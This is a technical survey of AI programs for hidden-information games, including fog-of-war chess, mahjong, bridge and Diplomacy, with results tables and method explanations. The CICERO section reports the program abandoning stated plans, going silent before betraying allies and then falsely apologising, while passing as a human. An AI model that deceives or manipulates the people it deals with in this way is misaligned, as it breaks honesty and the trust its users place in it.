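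Subgame solving is hard to apply to fog-of-war chess. White's best move depends on Black's reply, and Black will guard against every position that Black considers possible, including some that White knows are not the real one. How Black would play in those positions depends on what White would believe there, and so on. Standard subgame solving has to cover all of the common-knowledge set, which contains every position this reasoning can reach, however many steps it takes.

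In two-player Texas hold'em, the set contains at most the 1.6 million possible pairs of hands. To show how large it can get in fog-of-war chess, Zhang and Sandholm imagine that both sides push all eight pawns two squares and then shuffle their other pieces behind them. Each side has 24 squares to use. One bishop can stand on any of 12 light squares, the other on any of 12 dark ones, and the remaining six pieces fill the other 22 squares in

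22 × 21 × 20 × 19 × 18 × 17 / 4

ways, where the 4 allows for identical rooks and knights. That gives about 2 × 10^9 arrangements for one side and about 4 × 10^18 for both together.

The chain of reasoning about what each player thinks the other knows can be long even after two moves each. In one position, White has brought out both knights and Black has advanced two pawns. In another, White has moved a knight and a pawn, and Black has moved a pawn and the queen. Both players can easily tell these positions apart, but nine steps of "she thinks that he thinks" connect them, so a standard solver would have to consider both.

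Obscuro cuts the chain short by keeping only the positions that it considers possible and those that the opponent might consider possible if one of the first group were real. It treats all other positions as if it were common knowledge that they were impossible. *Subgame solving without common knowledge* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2021) introduced a version of this shortcut and used it in the previous best program. That program could not revise its own planned play in the second group of positions, while Obscuro can, which helps it find bluffs that bring an advantage many moves later. A version of Obscuro without this ability scored 42% against the full program.

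On each turn, Obscuro goes through four steps:

1. It lists every position consistent with what it has seen, about 17,000 on average and usually fewer than a million.
2. It reuses the relevant part of its search from the previous turn. If that covers fewer than 256 of the possible positions, it adds more at random. In the added positions, it assumes that the opponent can see the whole board.
3. It computes an approximate equilibrium of this small game with a refinement of CFR+, while other processor threads extend the search tree.
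4. When time runs out, it chooses a move from the latest strategy, mixing at most three moves.

Like DeepStack, Obscuro gives the opponent alternative payoffs, but it loses the safety guarantee because it ignores distant positions. Zhang and Sandholm's 2021 paper includes an example in which this shortcut makes a strategy worse, but in their tests on medium-sized games it always reduced exploitability.

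Obscuro judges positions with the chess engine Stockfish 14 instead of a neural network of its own. Stockfish evaluates each position as if both players could see everything, so it ignores their beliefs. Obscuro's search does take account of hidden information, and it looks almost 11 half-moves ahead on average with five seconds per move. Replacing Stockfish with a simple count of material and visible squares made the program much weaker, but the weakened version still scored 55% against the 2021 program.

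### Matches and playing style

| Opponent | Games | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous best program | 1,000 | 834 | 33 | 133 |
| People rated 1450 to 2006 on Chess.com | 100 | 97 | 0 | 3 |
| Top-ranked player, rated 2318 | 20 | 16 | 0 | 4 |

The second row leaves out 17 games in which, for example, someone disconnected or lost on purpose. The top-ranked player played Obscuro in August 2024, with three minutes per side plus two seconds per move. The player could study the first ten games overnight before playing the other ten. If the two had been equally strong, a result at least this lopsided would have occurred about 1.2% of the time. Obscuro is therefore very likely the stronger player, although 20 games gave one person little time to look for weaknesses. It ran on a desktop computer with a six-core processor.

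Stratego, which Ataraxos plays, has far more hidden information than fog-of-war chess. It therefore has the better claim to be the turn-based game with the most hidden information in which a program is superhuman, though Zhang and Sandholm describe fog-of-war chess that way.

A player in fog-of-war chess has to be unpredictable, because an opponent who could predict every move would in effect be playing ordinary chess. If White opens by moving the pawn in front of the queen's bishop two squares and Black replies by moving the queen's pawn two squares, White can bring the queen out to attack the king along a diagonal. Black has no reply that protects both the king and the queen's pawn. White gains almost a pawn on average by playing the queen move occasionally and developing a knight most of the time. If Black guesses wrong, the game can end on the third move, so even a perfect player would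 sometimes lose this way.

Too much randomness also weakened play. A version of Obscuro without the limits on mixing scored about 30% against the full program, probably because its calculations were unfinished and some of the moves it mixed in were bad.

Obscuro also bluffs. In one of its games against itself, White captured with an undefended bishop. Black could not see White's queen, and recapturing would have put Black's queen at risk if White's queen had been defending the bishop.

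### Suphx and four-player mahjong

In mahjong, players hold 13 tiles each and take turns drawing one and discarding one. The first to complete a winning hand of 14, usually four sets and a pair, wins the round. Players can also claim a tile that someone else discards, which interrupts the order of play. Li, Koyamada and colleagues (2020) built Suphx at Microsoft Research Asia to play Japanese mahjong. They estimate that more than 10^48 hidden arrangements of tiles are consistent with what a player has seen when choosing a move. Because of this number and the interruptions, they did not use CFR or tree search.

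Suphx uses five neural networks to choose discards and to decide whether to claim other players' tiles or declare riichi (a bet that the hand is one tile from winning). The networks first learned to imitate strong players on Tenhou, the most popular website for Japanese mahjong. The discard network trained on 15 million decisions and then predicted 76.7% of discards it had not seen. It improved further through self-play.

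A mahjong game on Tenhou lasts about 8 to 12 rounds, and players are ranked by their total score. Neither the final ranking nor the score for a single round is a good training signal. The ranking doesn't show which rounds a player played well, while a round's score can be misleading because a player who is far ahead may deliberately let someone else win the last round. Li and colleagues therefore trained a network Φ on the games of top players to predict the final reward from the rounds played so far. Suphx's reward for round k is

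Φ(after round k) − Φ(after round k − 1).

Suppose Φ predicts a final reward of 60 for the leader before the last round. The leader lets the third-placed player win a low-scoring hand, losing a few points but securing first place, which is worth 90. The reward for that round is 90 − 60 = +30, even though the leader lost points in it.

To train Suphx, the researchers also used hidden information, starting with an "oracle" that saw the other players' tiles and the tiles still to be drawn. They hid more and more of this information at random until the program saw only what a player sees, then trained it further with smaller updates, without which training was unstable. Having an ordinary program imitate the oracle had not worked well, because a program that cannot see the hidden tiles cannot copy decisions that depend on them. In simulated games, adding the learned reward to basic self-play made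 the program stronger, and adding the oracle method made it stronger still.

A third technique adapts the program during play. At the start of a round, Suphx deals the unseen tiles at random, plays out many possible rounds, and adjusts its network to suit its hand. In one example, the adapted program passed up an easy win that would still have left it in last place and played for a more valuable hand. With 100,000 simulated rounds per hand, the adapted version won 66% of the time against the unadapted one, but the researchers tested only a few hundred starting hands. The method was too slow for Tenhou's time limits, so Suphx played there without it.

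Tenhou ranks players in grades called dan. A player's stable rank estimates their long-term level, while their highest rank may reflect a lucky streak. The results below come from Tenhou's "expert room".

| Player | Games | Highest rank | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bakuuchi, an earlier program | 30,516 | 9 dan | 6.59 |
| NAGA, an earlier program | 9,649 | 8 dan | 6.64 |
| Top human players, combined | 8,031 | 10 dan | 7.46 |
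| Suphx | 5,760 | 10 dan | 8.74 |

Suphx ranked above 99.99% of Tenhou's ranked players. But Tenhou did not let programs into its top "phoenix room", where the best human players mostly played. The researchers compared Suphx with many 10-dan players using those players' occasional games in the expert room. They pooled these games because most of the players had played too few to measure separately. The result supports the claim that Suphx outperformed most top players, but not that it could beat the best of them.

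Luck in mahjong makes even a large difference in skill hard to see. Four equal players would each finish first 25% of the time. Suphx finished first in 29.3% of its games, compared with 28.0% for the top human players. It had a larger advantage in avoiding last place, which is especially important under Tenhou's scoring rules, and finished last in 18.7% of games compared with 20.5% for the top humans. Suphx rarely discarded a tile that let an opponent win, and it often kept a safe tile in reserve even when this slowed its own hand.

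### Stronger mahjong programs

On May 30, 2023, LuckyJ, a program from the Chinese company Tencent, also reached 10 dan. Haobo Fu, who worked on it, gives its stable rank as 10.68, higher than that of any person or program with more than 1,000 games in the expert room. According to TechNode's *Tencent's Mahjong AI sets new gaming record on international mahjong platform* (2023), LuckyJ reached 10 dan after 1,321 games, while Suphx needed 5,373 and NAGA, which had also improved since 2020, needed 26,598. LuckyJ's stable rank is almost two dan above Suphx's, but it is based on far fewer games, so the true difference could be noticeably smaller or larger.

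Researchers often use Mortal, an open mahjong program, as a reference opponent. *Text Is the Bottleneck* (2026) reports that expert players in the phoenix room made Mortal's first choice in 81.1% of 153,244 decisions and one of its top two choices in 94.7%.

Chinese official mahjong has 81 scoring patterns, and a winning hand must be worth at least eight points. *Mahjong AI Competition*, by Lu and Li, describes three contests for programs that play this variant. To reduce the effect of luck, the organizers dealt the same tiles to the same seats 24 times, once for each way of seating the four programs. The rankings still took hundreds of rounds to stabilize. Programs that learned from scratch by self-play never tried some winning patterns, and programs that had learned those patterns by imitation could lose them during self-play.

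LuckyJ beat six professionals at this version too, TechNode reported. JueJong, a 2022 program that combined CFR with reinforcement learning, beat a human champion at the two-player form of the game. The four-player form remains unsolved, according to *Adapting Rules of Official International Mahjong for Online Players* (2026). A program can beat professionals, as LuckyJ did, without solving the game.

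### NooK's bridge match

Bridge is a game for two pairs of partners, and each player holds 13 cards. Play begins with an auction, in which bids both describe a player's cards and commit their side to winning a certain number of tricks. The winning bid becomes the contract. One player on the winning side, the declarer, then plays both their own cards and their partner's, which lie face up on the table as the "dummy", while the other pair defends.

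In March 2022, NooK, a program from the French company NukkAI, was measured against the results of eight world champions in a two-day match in Paris. The champions played 800 deals in 80 sets of ten, according to a Guardian report quoted in Slashdot's *AI Beats Eight World Champions at Bridge*. There was no auction, and each champion played as declarer against a pair of the strongest bridge programs of the time. Brogan reports in *AI based on Imperial research beats world champion bridge players* that NooK beat the champions' results by a substantial margin.

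The match left out the auction and defense, the two parts of bridge where partners must exchange information. A declarer controls both hands and has nobody to signal to. Noam Brown, who had worked on Libratus and Pluribus, objected that NooK had skipped bidding, "the hardest part". He also objected that playing with adaptable people is much harder than playing with a fixed program. Fortune (2022) quoted him as saying that bridge "remains an unsolved challenge for A.I."

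Still, beating champions as declarer was an achievement, because the declarer has to infer where the opponents' hidden cards are. NooK also used an unusual method, combining neural networks with a technique that learns logical rules and attaches probabilities to them. People can read these rules, which makes the program's reasoning easier to follow than that of a neural network alone.

### Full bridge in 2026

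Researchers usually test bridge programs against WBridge5, a French program that entered the World Bridge Federation's *22nd World Computer-Bridge Championship* in 2018 as the winner of the two previous titles. Each team in that contest had four copies of one program, so partners interpreted bids the same way.

Bidding programs have steadily improved against WBridge5. Margins are in International Match Points (IMPs), which bridge players use to compare scores on the same deal. Early programs won by 0.25 and 0.41 IMPs per deal, but over only 64 games each. Later ones won by 0.63 and 0.85. *A Simple, Solid, and Reproducible Baseline for Bridge Bidding AI* (2024) reported a margin of 1.24 over 1,000 games. Its program first learned from examples of a standard American bidding system, then improved through reinforcement learning.

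In September 2026, *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* presented an automated process that developed bidding rules and search methods for the full game of bridge. Adding search to the bidding rules helped in all five settings the researchers tried, and the best setting won 72.5% of the time against the same rules without search. But the process was unreliable. In one of five runs, the rules rewarded higher bids without limit, so the program kept bidding up to grand slams (contracts to win all 13 tricks) that it could not make. This version still beat its counterpart without search, but it lost to WBridge5 by more than 5,000 points per deal.

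These results come from play against another program, not champion pairs, so Brown's 2022 assessment of bridge still seems to hold for the full game.

### What each game let the designers skip

Fog-of-war chess is close enough to ordinary chess that Zhang and Sandholm could use Stockfish's evaluations instead of training a network. They could also store every position consistent with what a player has seen, since players keep gathering information and the list seldom grows too long. Neither method would work in Stratego, which has no ready-made engine and far too many possible arrangements of pieces to store.

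Suphx's designers did not use search during play or try to find an equilibrium, which would have guaranteed little in a four-player game. Suphx could learn from millions of expert decisions. Mahjong also rewards a player for building a good hand efficiently, whatever the opponents do. Some of Suphx's inputs estimate the chance and value of completing different hands without taking the opponents into account.

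Bridge separates bidding from card play, so researchers can work on one without the other. NooK needed no partner, and the bidding programs could rely on partners that bid exactly as they did. A program playing with a person would have to bid, defend and learn that person's conventions.

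## Diplomacy without talking: learning to play with humans

Bridge partners can agree on conventions before they play, but players in no-press Diplomacy have to cooperate with strangers and can communicate only through the orders they give their units. A program that works perfectly with copies of itself may therefore be useless as an ally to a person.

### Orders and support

The seven powers are Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey. The map has 75 provinces, 34 of which are supply centers. Each player starts with three or four centers and one unit per center. Units move in spring and again in fall. After the fall moves, players who have gained centers may build new units, and players who have lost centers must disband any units they can no longer maintain.

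A unit can move, hold its province, or support another unit, and a fleet can also carry an army across water. Players may support each other's units as well as their own.

Suppose a German army holds the supply center of Belgium. A French army is next to it in Picardy, and an English fleet is in the North Sea, which also borders Belgium. Neither can dislodge the German army without the other's support.

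| | English fleet moves to Belgium | English fleet supports the French army |
|---|---|---|
| French army moves to Belgium | All three units stay where they are | France takes Belgium |
| French army supports the English fleet | England takes Belgium | Nobody moves |

Both neighbors may welcome either capture, since it weakens Germany. But a capture succeeds only if their orders match, and the rules don't specify which of the two to attempt. Since the players can't agree by message, they depend on habits and on hints, such as supporting another player's unit to propose an alliance. Where the site accepts impossible orders, players can use those as hints too.

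Diplomacy players coordinate less well when they can only signal through their moves than when they can talk. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) compared human games with and without private messages. In both, about one support order in seven was for another player's unit. In games with messages, 23.6% of those orders decided whether an attack or defense succeeded, compared with only 7.7% in games without them.

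### Why self-play can miss human conventions

With enough computing power, self-play can in principle solve any two-player zero-sum game, but more computing power does not determine whether France or England should take Belgium in Diplomacy. If every copy of a program expects France to attack and England to support, the copies always succeed, so training does not reward learning to play it the other way around. A human playing England who expects France to support will move a fleet to Belgium, the two units will block each other, and the human may look for another ally.

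The Lemonade Stand Game has the same difficulty, because each player can follow an equilibrium strategy without the combined strategies forming an equilibrium. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) compares this difficulty to language. Programs that developed a language through self-play would almost certainly not arrive at English, however long they trained.

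DipNet, which Paquette and colleagues trained to imitate moves from more than 150,000 human games, showed an early sign of the problem. Further training by self-play made it support other players' units more often, but the share of those supports that made a difference fell from 10.2% to 5.3%.

SearchBot, a 2020 program from Facebook AI Research, stayed closer to human play. It searched one turn ahead for an approximate equilibrium among moves rated as likely by a network trained to imitate human players. It assumed that everyone would play like that network afterward. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* reports that SearchBot averaged 26.6% of a win over 116 anonymous games on a Diplomacy website, where an average player scores 14.3%, and ranked 17th of 901 players.

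Bakhtin and colleagues trained DORA, a Diplomacy agent, from scratch in 2021. A player often has more than 10^20 possible combinations of orders, so DORA finds an approximate equilibrium among a short list of them. It then randomly changes the orders of a few neighboring units and adds the best new combination to the list if it is an improvement, much as the double oracle algorithm does.

In the two-player version, France against Austria, DORA played 26 games against top human players, who could practice against it first. It won all 13 games as Austria and scored 73% as France, which is much harder to win with. The seven-player results were very different. In the table, one copy of a program plays six copies of another, and a score of 14.3% means the two programs are equally good.

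| One copy | Six copies | Score of the single copy |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a separate training run | 7.5% |
| Separate DORA run | DORA | 3.2% |

In the last two rows, the two versions of DORA came from the same method and differed only in the random numbers used in training, yet each did badly among copies of the other. Incompatible conventions can explain this more easily than a lack of skill can.

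These opponents were all programs. In a 2022 tournament with people, DORA averaged 13% over 50 games. Three Diplomacy experts reviewed some of the games without knowing which program had played them. One said that DORA seemed to misjudge what people were likely to do, for example by repeatedly expecting a neighbor not to attack, and that it did not allow for vindictiveness. The experts also criticized its openings and tactics, so mismatched conventions may not fully explain the result.

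### Strangers in Hanabi

The same problem arises in Hanabi, a fully cooperative game in which players rely on hints about cards they cannot see. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives an example of a convention that self-play might produce, in which hinting "blue" tells a partner to play the leftmost card. This works well between copies of the same agent, but a stranger would think the hint was about blue cards.

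*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) tested a leading self-play program that averaged 23.99 of 25 points with itself but 20.99 with versions that differed only in their training's random seed. It did significantly worse with people than a program trained by other-play, the paper's own method, which shuffles the colors between partners during training so that no convention can depend on a particular color.

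Other-play needs no human data, but it removes only conventions that depend on interchangeable features such as colors. It cannot teach a program which of the remaining conventions people use. Hanabi with unfamiliar partners was still a standard test in late 2025, according to *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (2025).

### piKL: a penalty for straying from human play

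Programs can learn conventions from records of human games, but imitation alone makes a weak player. Self-play that only starts from imitation drifts away from human habits. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced piKL, a method that searches for better moves while penalizing departures from human play. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure D(π, ρ) that Ataraxos uses to compare two strategies.

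Let τ be a policy trained to imitate people, which Jacob and colleagues call the anchor. Each player in the search tries to maximize

u(π) − λ × D(π, τ),

where u(π) is the average payoff of policy π against the other players and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Unlike the reference strategy in DeepNash, the anchor never moves, because the aim is to remain compatible with people.

In Diplomacy, the search runs on every turn:

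1. The imitation network proposes up to 30 likely combinations of orders for each of the seven players.
2. Each player draws one combination from their current policy.
3. For each combination a, the program estimates what it would have earned against the others' draws, and updates its average over all rounds so far, Q(a).
4. Each player's new policy chooses a with a probability proportional to exp[(Q(a) + λ × log τ(a)) / (κ + λ)].
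5. After many repetitions of steps 2 to 4, the program plays the average of its policies from all rounds.

The number κ starts larger and shrinks toward zero, which keeps the first few draws from having too much influence.

Suppose France can either support England's move into Belgium or pull its army back to Burgundy, and people choose support 80% of the time. So far, support has earned France an average of 0.15 of a win, and Burgundy 0.17. λ and κ are both 0.01.

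| | Support England | Move to Burgundy |
|---|---|---|
| Average payoff Q | 0.1500 | 0.1700 |
| λ × log τ | −0.0022 | −0.0161 |
| Sum | 0.1478 | 0.1539 |
| Sum divided by κ + λ | 7.39 | 7.70 |
| New probability | 42% | 58% |

Without the penalty, the probability of support would have fallen to 12%. If the next two rounds gave 38% and 35% and the search stopped there, France would support England with the average probability, 38%.

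Late in the search, when κ is close to zero, the choice depends on λ. With the same payoffs, France would support England 77% of the time at a λ of 0.1, 35% at 0.01, and almost never at 0.001. A very large λ reproduces human play, mistakes included, while a very small one follows the payoffs almost entirely. Because the penalty applies to all seven players, the payoffs are also calculated with opponents and allies who behave roughly as people do.

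Jacob and colleagues proved an upper bound, inversely proportional to λ, on the average policy's distance from the anchor. In two-player zero-sum games, the average policy is also close to an equilibrium, with an error that grows with λ. They had no such guarantee for seven players, so they relied on experiments.

With the penalty weight λ at 0.1, the program predicted human orders about as well as the imitation network and scored 1.4 times as much against six copies of that network. With λ at 0.001, it scored about 5% more than search without a penalty and predicted people better. A mild penalty therefore made the program stronger and more human-like, at least against opponents trained on human games.

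### The 2022 tournament

Bakhtin and colleagues built the penalty into self-play training to produce Diplodocus. They replaced the single λ with several values, because some people stick to common moves and others calculate more. In each round of search, every player draws a value at random from 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. The program then plays the policy for 0.0001, the most payoff-driven type, but still models the other players as a mix that includes more conventional types. On the first turn it uses a stronger penalty, so that its openings look more like people's.

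The researchers trained two versions, Diplodocus-Low and Diplodocus-High, with weaker and stronger penalties. Both entered a tournament of 200 games with 62 people recruited from Diplomacy mailing lists and a Diplomacy website. Each game had six people and one program. The people knew that a program was present but not which player it was. They earned an hourly wage instead of prizes, to discourage collusion.

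The other two programs were DORA and BRBot. BRBot learned a best response to the imitation policy. The rankings cover the 43 participants who played at least five games, including the four programs.

| Participant | Rank | Average score | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% ± 4% | 50 |
| Highest-ranked person | 2 | 25% ± 6% | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% ± 4% | 50 |
| BRBot | 6 | 23% ± 4% | 50 |
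| DORA | 32 | 13% ± 3% | 50 |

The ± figures are standard errors, so luck could explain the order of the first few places. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude only that Diplodocus played at least at expert level for this group, not that it was better than the best human players. The contractor running the tournament also ended many of the first 80 or so games earlier than planned.

BRBot's result suggests that a good model of people accounts for much of the strength, even without human-regularized self-play. The evidence that the full method adds strength comes mainly from games among programs, in which the two versions of Diplodocus averaged 29% and 28% and BRBot averaged 18%.

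All three experts chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest program and as the one they would most like to cooperate with, but they disagreed on which version. One called Diplodocus-Low's play exceptional, while another, who saw different games, called it very weak. They also faulted Diplodocus-High for tending to repeat an alliance offer after the other player had refused it, and Diplodocus-Low for seeming to reconsider its alliances every turn.

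The same idea worked in Hanabi. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), programs that combined piKL with reinforcement learning did better with unfamiliar human partners than human experts did.

### DipLLM

Later work has tried to reach this level with much less computing. *DipLLM* (Xu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) adapted Llama 3 8B, a general language model with eight billion parameters, to no-press Diplomacy. The model reads a written description of the board and chooses an order for one unit at a time, given the orders it has already chosen, so it faces a few dozen options at each step instead of an enormous number of combinations. Its training examples came from games played by DipNet, and piKL supplied the value of each move.

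Xu and colleagues compared DipLLM with CICERO in no-press play. CICERO, Meta's 2022 program for Diplomacy with messages, also learned with a penalty for straying from human play. In a pool of five programs, none of which searched during play, DipLLM averaged 23.0% and CICERO 20.8%. DipLLM also scored more than an equal one-seventh share when it played alone against six copies of CICERO that did search. The researchers estimated that DipLLM needed 1.5% as much training data as CICERO, although they had to infer CICERO's figure from the number of graphics processors it used.

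Both changes to the language model improved its score. Against six copies of DipNet, DipLLM scored 29.4%, compared with 9.9% without the extra training and 0.8% when it had to choose all its orders at once. In a separate pool with general-purpose models that had no Diplomacy training, DipLLM averaged 60.7%, compared with 16.3% for OpenAI's o3-mini and 14.6% for DeepSeek-R1.

Xu and colleagues did not test DipLLM against people. Its training data came from a program that imitates people, which should help DipLLM follow human conventions. But DORA's results show that a program's scores against other programs can poorly predict how well it cooperates with human players.

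## CICERO: negotiating in Diplomacy

CICERO, which Meta introduced in November 2022, was the first program to reach human level at Diplomacy with private messages. It combines a language model with a planner much like that of Diplodocus, and the planner determines what the language model writes about.

### One turn

CICERO works through these steps during each negotiation period:

1. It predicts every player's orders from the board and from its own conversation with that player.
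2. It chooses the orders that do best against those predictions.
3. It forms an intent for each message, made up of the orders it plans to give and the orders it wants the recipient to give.
4. A language model writes candidate messages to fit the intent.
5. Filters throw out bad candidates, and CICERO sends one of the rest.
6. After every message it sends or receives, it plans again. When time runs out, it plays its latest plan.

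Bakhtin and colleagues show how a single reply can change CICERO's plan. CICERO, playing France, has been fighting England and proposes a truce so that England can attack Russia and France can attack Italy.

| England's reply | CICERO's new plan |
|---|---|
| Agrees to leave the English Channel if the French fleet withdraws | Expects England to withdraw (85%), pulls its fleet back and starts moving armies away from the coast |
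| Refuses, because France has attacked all game | Expects an English attack (about 90%), attacks Edinburgh and keeps its armies on the coast |
| Agrees, but only if French armies also leave Kiel and Holland | Pulls its fleet back but keeps its armies on the coast, because leaving would expose France |

The predictions start from a network that imitates how people play after a given conversation. Used alone, this network is easily misled by false messages. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) describes a position in which the network gave England a 94% chance of shipping an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium, although England had agreed to nothing, and the network gave Belgium an 85% chance. In human games, such thanks usually follow a real agreement, so the network treated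 the thanks as a sign of one.

CICERO corrects for this with piKL, the search that balances a player's payoff against human habits. If a promised move would hurt the player who promised it, the search lowers the probability of that move, without trying to judge whether the message is honest.

Because conversations are private, CICERO runs this search separately with each of the other six players. If Italy and Austria have discussed a move to Venice, France should not react to a plan it has not heard. But separate predictions miss agreements between other players. Suppose France is equally likely to attack the Ruhr or Munich, and Germany is equally likely to support either attack. Treated separately, their orders match half the time. If the two usually coordinate, the orders might match 90% of the time. CICERO therefore draws 1,000 combinations of the other players' orders and weights each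 by

(probability that the players give these orders together) / (product of the probabilities of each player's orders).

In this example, each matching combination gets a weight of 0.45/0.25 = 1.8 and each mismatch a weight of 0.05/0.25 = 0.2.

CICERO then picks the orders a that maximize

u(a) + 0.003 × log τ(a),

where u(a) is its average score against the predicted orders, as a share of a win, and τ(a) is the probability that a person would give those orders after the same conversations. If one plan is ten times as likely as another given what CICERO has written, the less likely plan has to be worth about 0.007 of a win more. An average player scores 0.143, so the conversation acts as little more than a tiebreaker. This is how CICERO can describe a plan sincerely and abandon it a few minutes later.

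The estimates of u come from self-play without messages, because simulating conversations would have taken too much computing power. A penalty kept the seven players' combined orders close to combinations that people play, and those combinations already reflect private agreements. When the researchers replaced these estimates with ones learned only from human games, CICERO's score against six programs that imitate people fell from 32.0% to 25.8%.

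When CICERO decides what to ask of another player, it considers only orders that the player might plausibly give and that a person might plausibly discuss. It then proposes the ones that help CICERO most.

### Labeling 12.9 million messages

The language model, which has 2.7 billion parameters, learned first from internet text and then from the 12.9 million messages in 40,408 games on webDiplomacy.net. Imitation alone would have made it negotiate about as well as the people who wrote those messages, but what it said would have had no connection to CICERO's plans. To make it follow a plan, the researchers needed to attach an intent to each message.

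The orders players gave at the end of a turn would be poor labels, because the writer of a message may have been lying or may have changed plans later. The researchers therefore trained a separate model to predict orders from conversations, using only turns in which players seemed truthful. To find those turns, they estimated how likely a player was to receive a message such as "you lied to me last turn" at the start of the next turn, and dropped the 5% of turns where this was most likely.

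To label a message, this model read the conversation only up to that point. The researchers added an invented ending in which both players confirmed they had entered their orders. The model then predicted what each player would do, and this prediction became the label.

The CICERO team tested the labeling model on 194 hand-labeled messages. Labels from a basic version included the orders mentioned in the message 77% of the time. Starting from a model already trained on Diplomacy messages raised this to 87%, adding the invented agreement raised it to 93%, and dropping the suspicious turns raised it to 97%.

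During play, the planner supplies the intent. Two Diplomacy experts from the team rated messages in 126 situations without knowing which version of the model had written them.

| What the model received | Fits the board | Fits the plan | High quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 62% | 76% | 21% |
| Conversation and board | 84% | 83% | 29% |
| Conversation, board and intent | 87% | 93% | 37% |

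CICERO's messages therefore usually describe what it plans to do when it writes them, though *AI Deception* (2023) disputes that this made it honest.

### The filters

Even with an intent, the model wrote many messages that made no sense, so CICERO checked each one before sending it.

| Filter | What it removes | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsense | Messages that contradict the board or the conversation | 53% of messages in the league games |
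| Intent | Messages that make CICERO's own planned orders look less likely | 19% of messages in the league games |
| Value | Messages that would lead the recipient to act against CICERO's interests | The worst three of eight candidates, in roughly 15% of cases |
| Simple rules | Repetition, very short replies, insults, and chat about time zones or earlier games | 15% of a sample of 1,330 messages |

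The nonsense filter consists of 16 classifiers. The researchers trained each one to tell real messages from ones they had corrupted, for example by swapping place names, changing numbers or negations, or removing the part of the conversation that a message answered. In a test on 362 messages, the filter caught 83% of the nonsense. It also removed many good messages, but CICERO could write replacements.

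The intent filter removed 65% of the messages that contradicted the plan, but it also removed 24% of the others. Only 20 of the 1,013 messages in that test contradicted the plan, so the 65% is rough.

CICERO writes messages from its true plan, so it could warn Germany that it is about to attack Munich. The value filter is meant to remove such messages. For each candidate message, CICERO predicts what orders the recipient would give after reading it, then estimates how well its own planned orders would do against them. If the estimates for the best and worst of eight candidates differ enough, it drops the bottom three and picks at random from the rest. When experts preferred one message to another, 62% of the time they favored the one the filter kept.

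Markus Zijlstra, a Diplomacy expert on the team, recalls in *AI Finds A Way* that CICERO often stopped writing to players it was about to betray, because every candidate message was honest about the attack and the value filter rejected them all. On the next turn, CICERO would often apologize for not having seen the other player's message in time. The model had learned this excuse from people, who often use it after a silence. Players frequently accepted it and kept cooperating. Brown and colleagues describe a value filter that removes only three of eight candidates, so the other filters probably contributed to the silence.

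Some mistakes got through. In one test game, CICERO, as Austria, asked Italy to move an army to Venice and later objected to the move.

CICERO also needed a way to decide when to send messages. A network trained on human games predicted whether a player would send another message, but the top 5% of players send almost 2.5 times as many messages as the average. The researchers therefore added rules to make CICERO write more often, such as trying to message everyone at the start of each turn for the first two years of the game.

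### The league

CICERO played 40 games in a league on webDiplomacy.net between August 19 and October 13, 2022. Players had five minutes to negotiate each turn, and games stopped after the game year 1908, which kept them under two hours. CICERO sent 5,277 messages, or about 130 per game.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Average score of CICERO | 25.8% |
| Average score of its 82 opponents | 12.4% |
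| Rank among all 83 participants | 10th |
| Rank among the 46 who played more than one game | 4th |
| Rank among the 19 who played at least five games | 2nd |

Meta reported that CICERO more than doubled its opponents' average score and finished in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. CICERO's average score was 25.8%, which is 1.8 times an equal share of 14.3%. Because the scores in a game add up to 100%, this left an average of 12.4% for the other six players. Among people who played at least five games, only one ranked above CICERO, averaging 35% over 11 games. Within the league, CICERO also won an eight-game tournament that ranked its 21 participants by their three best games.

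Meta did not tell the opponents that they were playing a program. The website had a general notice about AI research, but the players learned about CICERO only after the study, when the researchers asked for their consent to publish the conversations. The researchers wanted to test whether CICERO could pass as a person. They also expected disclosure to distort the results, because some players in an earlier no-press experiment had tried to identify the program so they could attack it. No player voiced a suspicion during a game, though one did in a chat afterward.

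Short turns probably helped CICERO go unnoticed. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that the time pressure hid its mistakes, and that longer negotiations would be a harder test. In his 2022 critique *On the Diplomacy AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that the format also helped CICERO win, because five-minute turns gave people little time to think and write to six others. The team's setup supports this point, since CICERO used a separate computer for its conversation with each player and another to update its orders.

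Mowshowitz also called the planner "mediocre at tactics and lousy at strategy", based on one sample game. One of the paper's authors, who had placed third in that year's North American championship, replied on Mowshowitz's blog that expert players considered its tactics extremely strong and saw more room for improvement in its dialogue. Mowshowitz, who had played one tournament game of Diplomacy, updated his post with notes about these objections.

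### How much the messages helped

Meta (2022) credited CICERO with mastering negotiation and alliance-building. The league score cannot show how much either skill contributed, because good tactics would also raise it. The supplement gives a more direct measure by counting how often one player ordered a unit to support another player's move and the other player made that move. The figures below are per-game averages from the league.

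| Source of the orders | Coordinated support moves per game |
|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High, which ignores messages | 1.6 |
| CICERO's plan before any messages in the turn | 2.1 |
| CICERO's final orders | 2.6 |
| Human players in the same games | 3.5 |

Talking improved CICERO's coordination by about a quarter, but pairs of people still coordinated better.

Simulated games gave mixed evidence on the value of CICERO's messages. Against six programs that imitate people, CICERO scored 32.0% with messages and 13.7% without. But its score rose to 50.4% when it sent about four times as many, and removing the intents did not lower its score. Brown and colleagues explain that the imitators had learned to be friendly toward anyone who wrote to them often, whatever the messages said. Against six copies of CICERO, sending more messages made almost no difference. A copy that neither wrote messages nor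 took account of them scored 10.5%, below the equal share of 14.3%, so messages helped there too.

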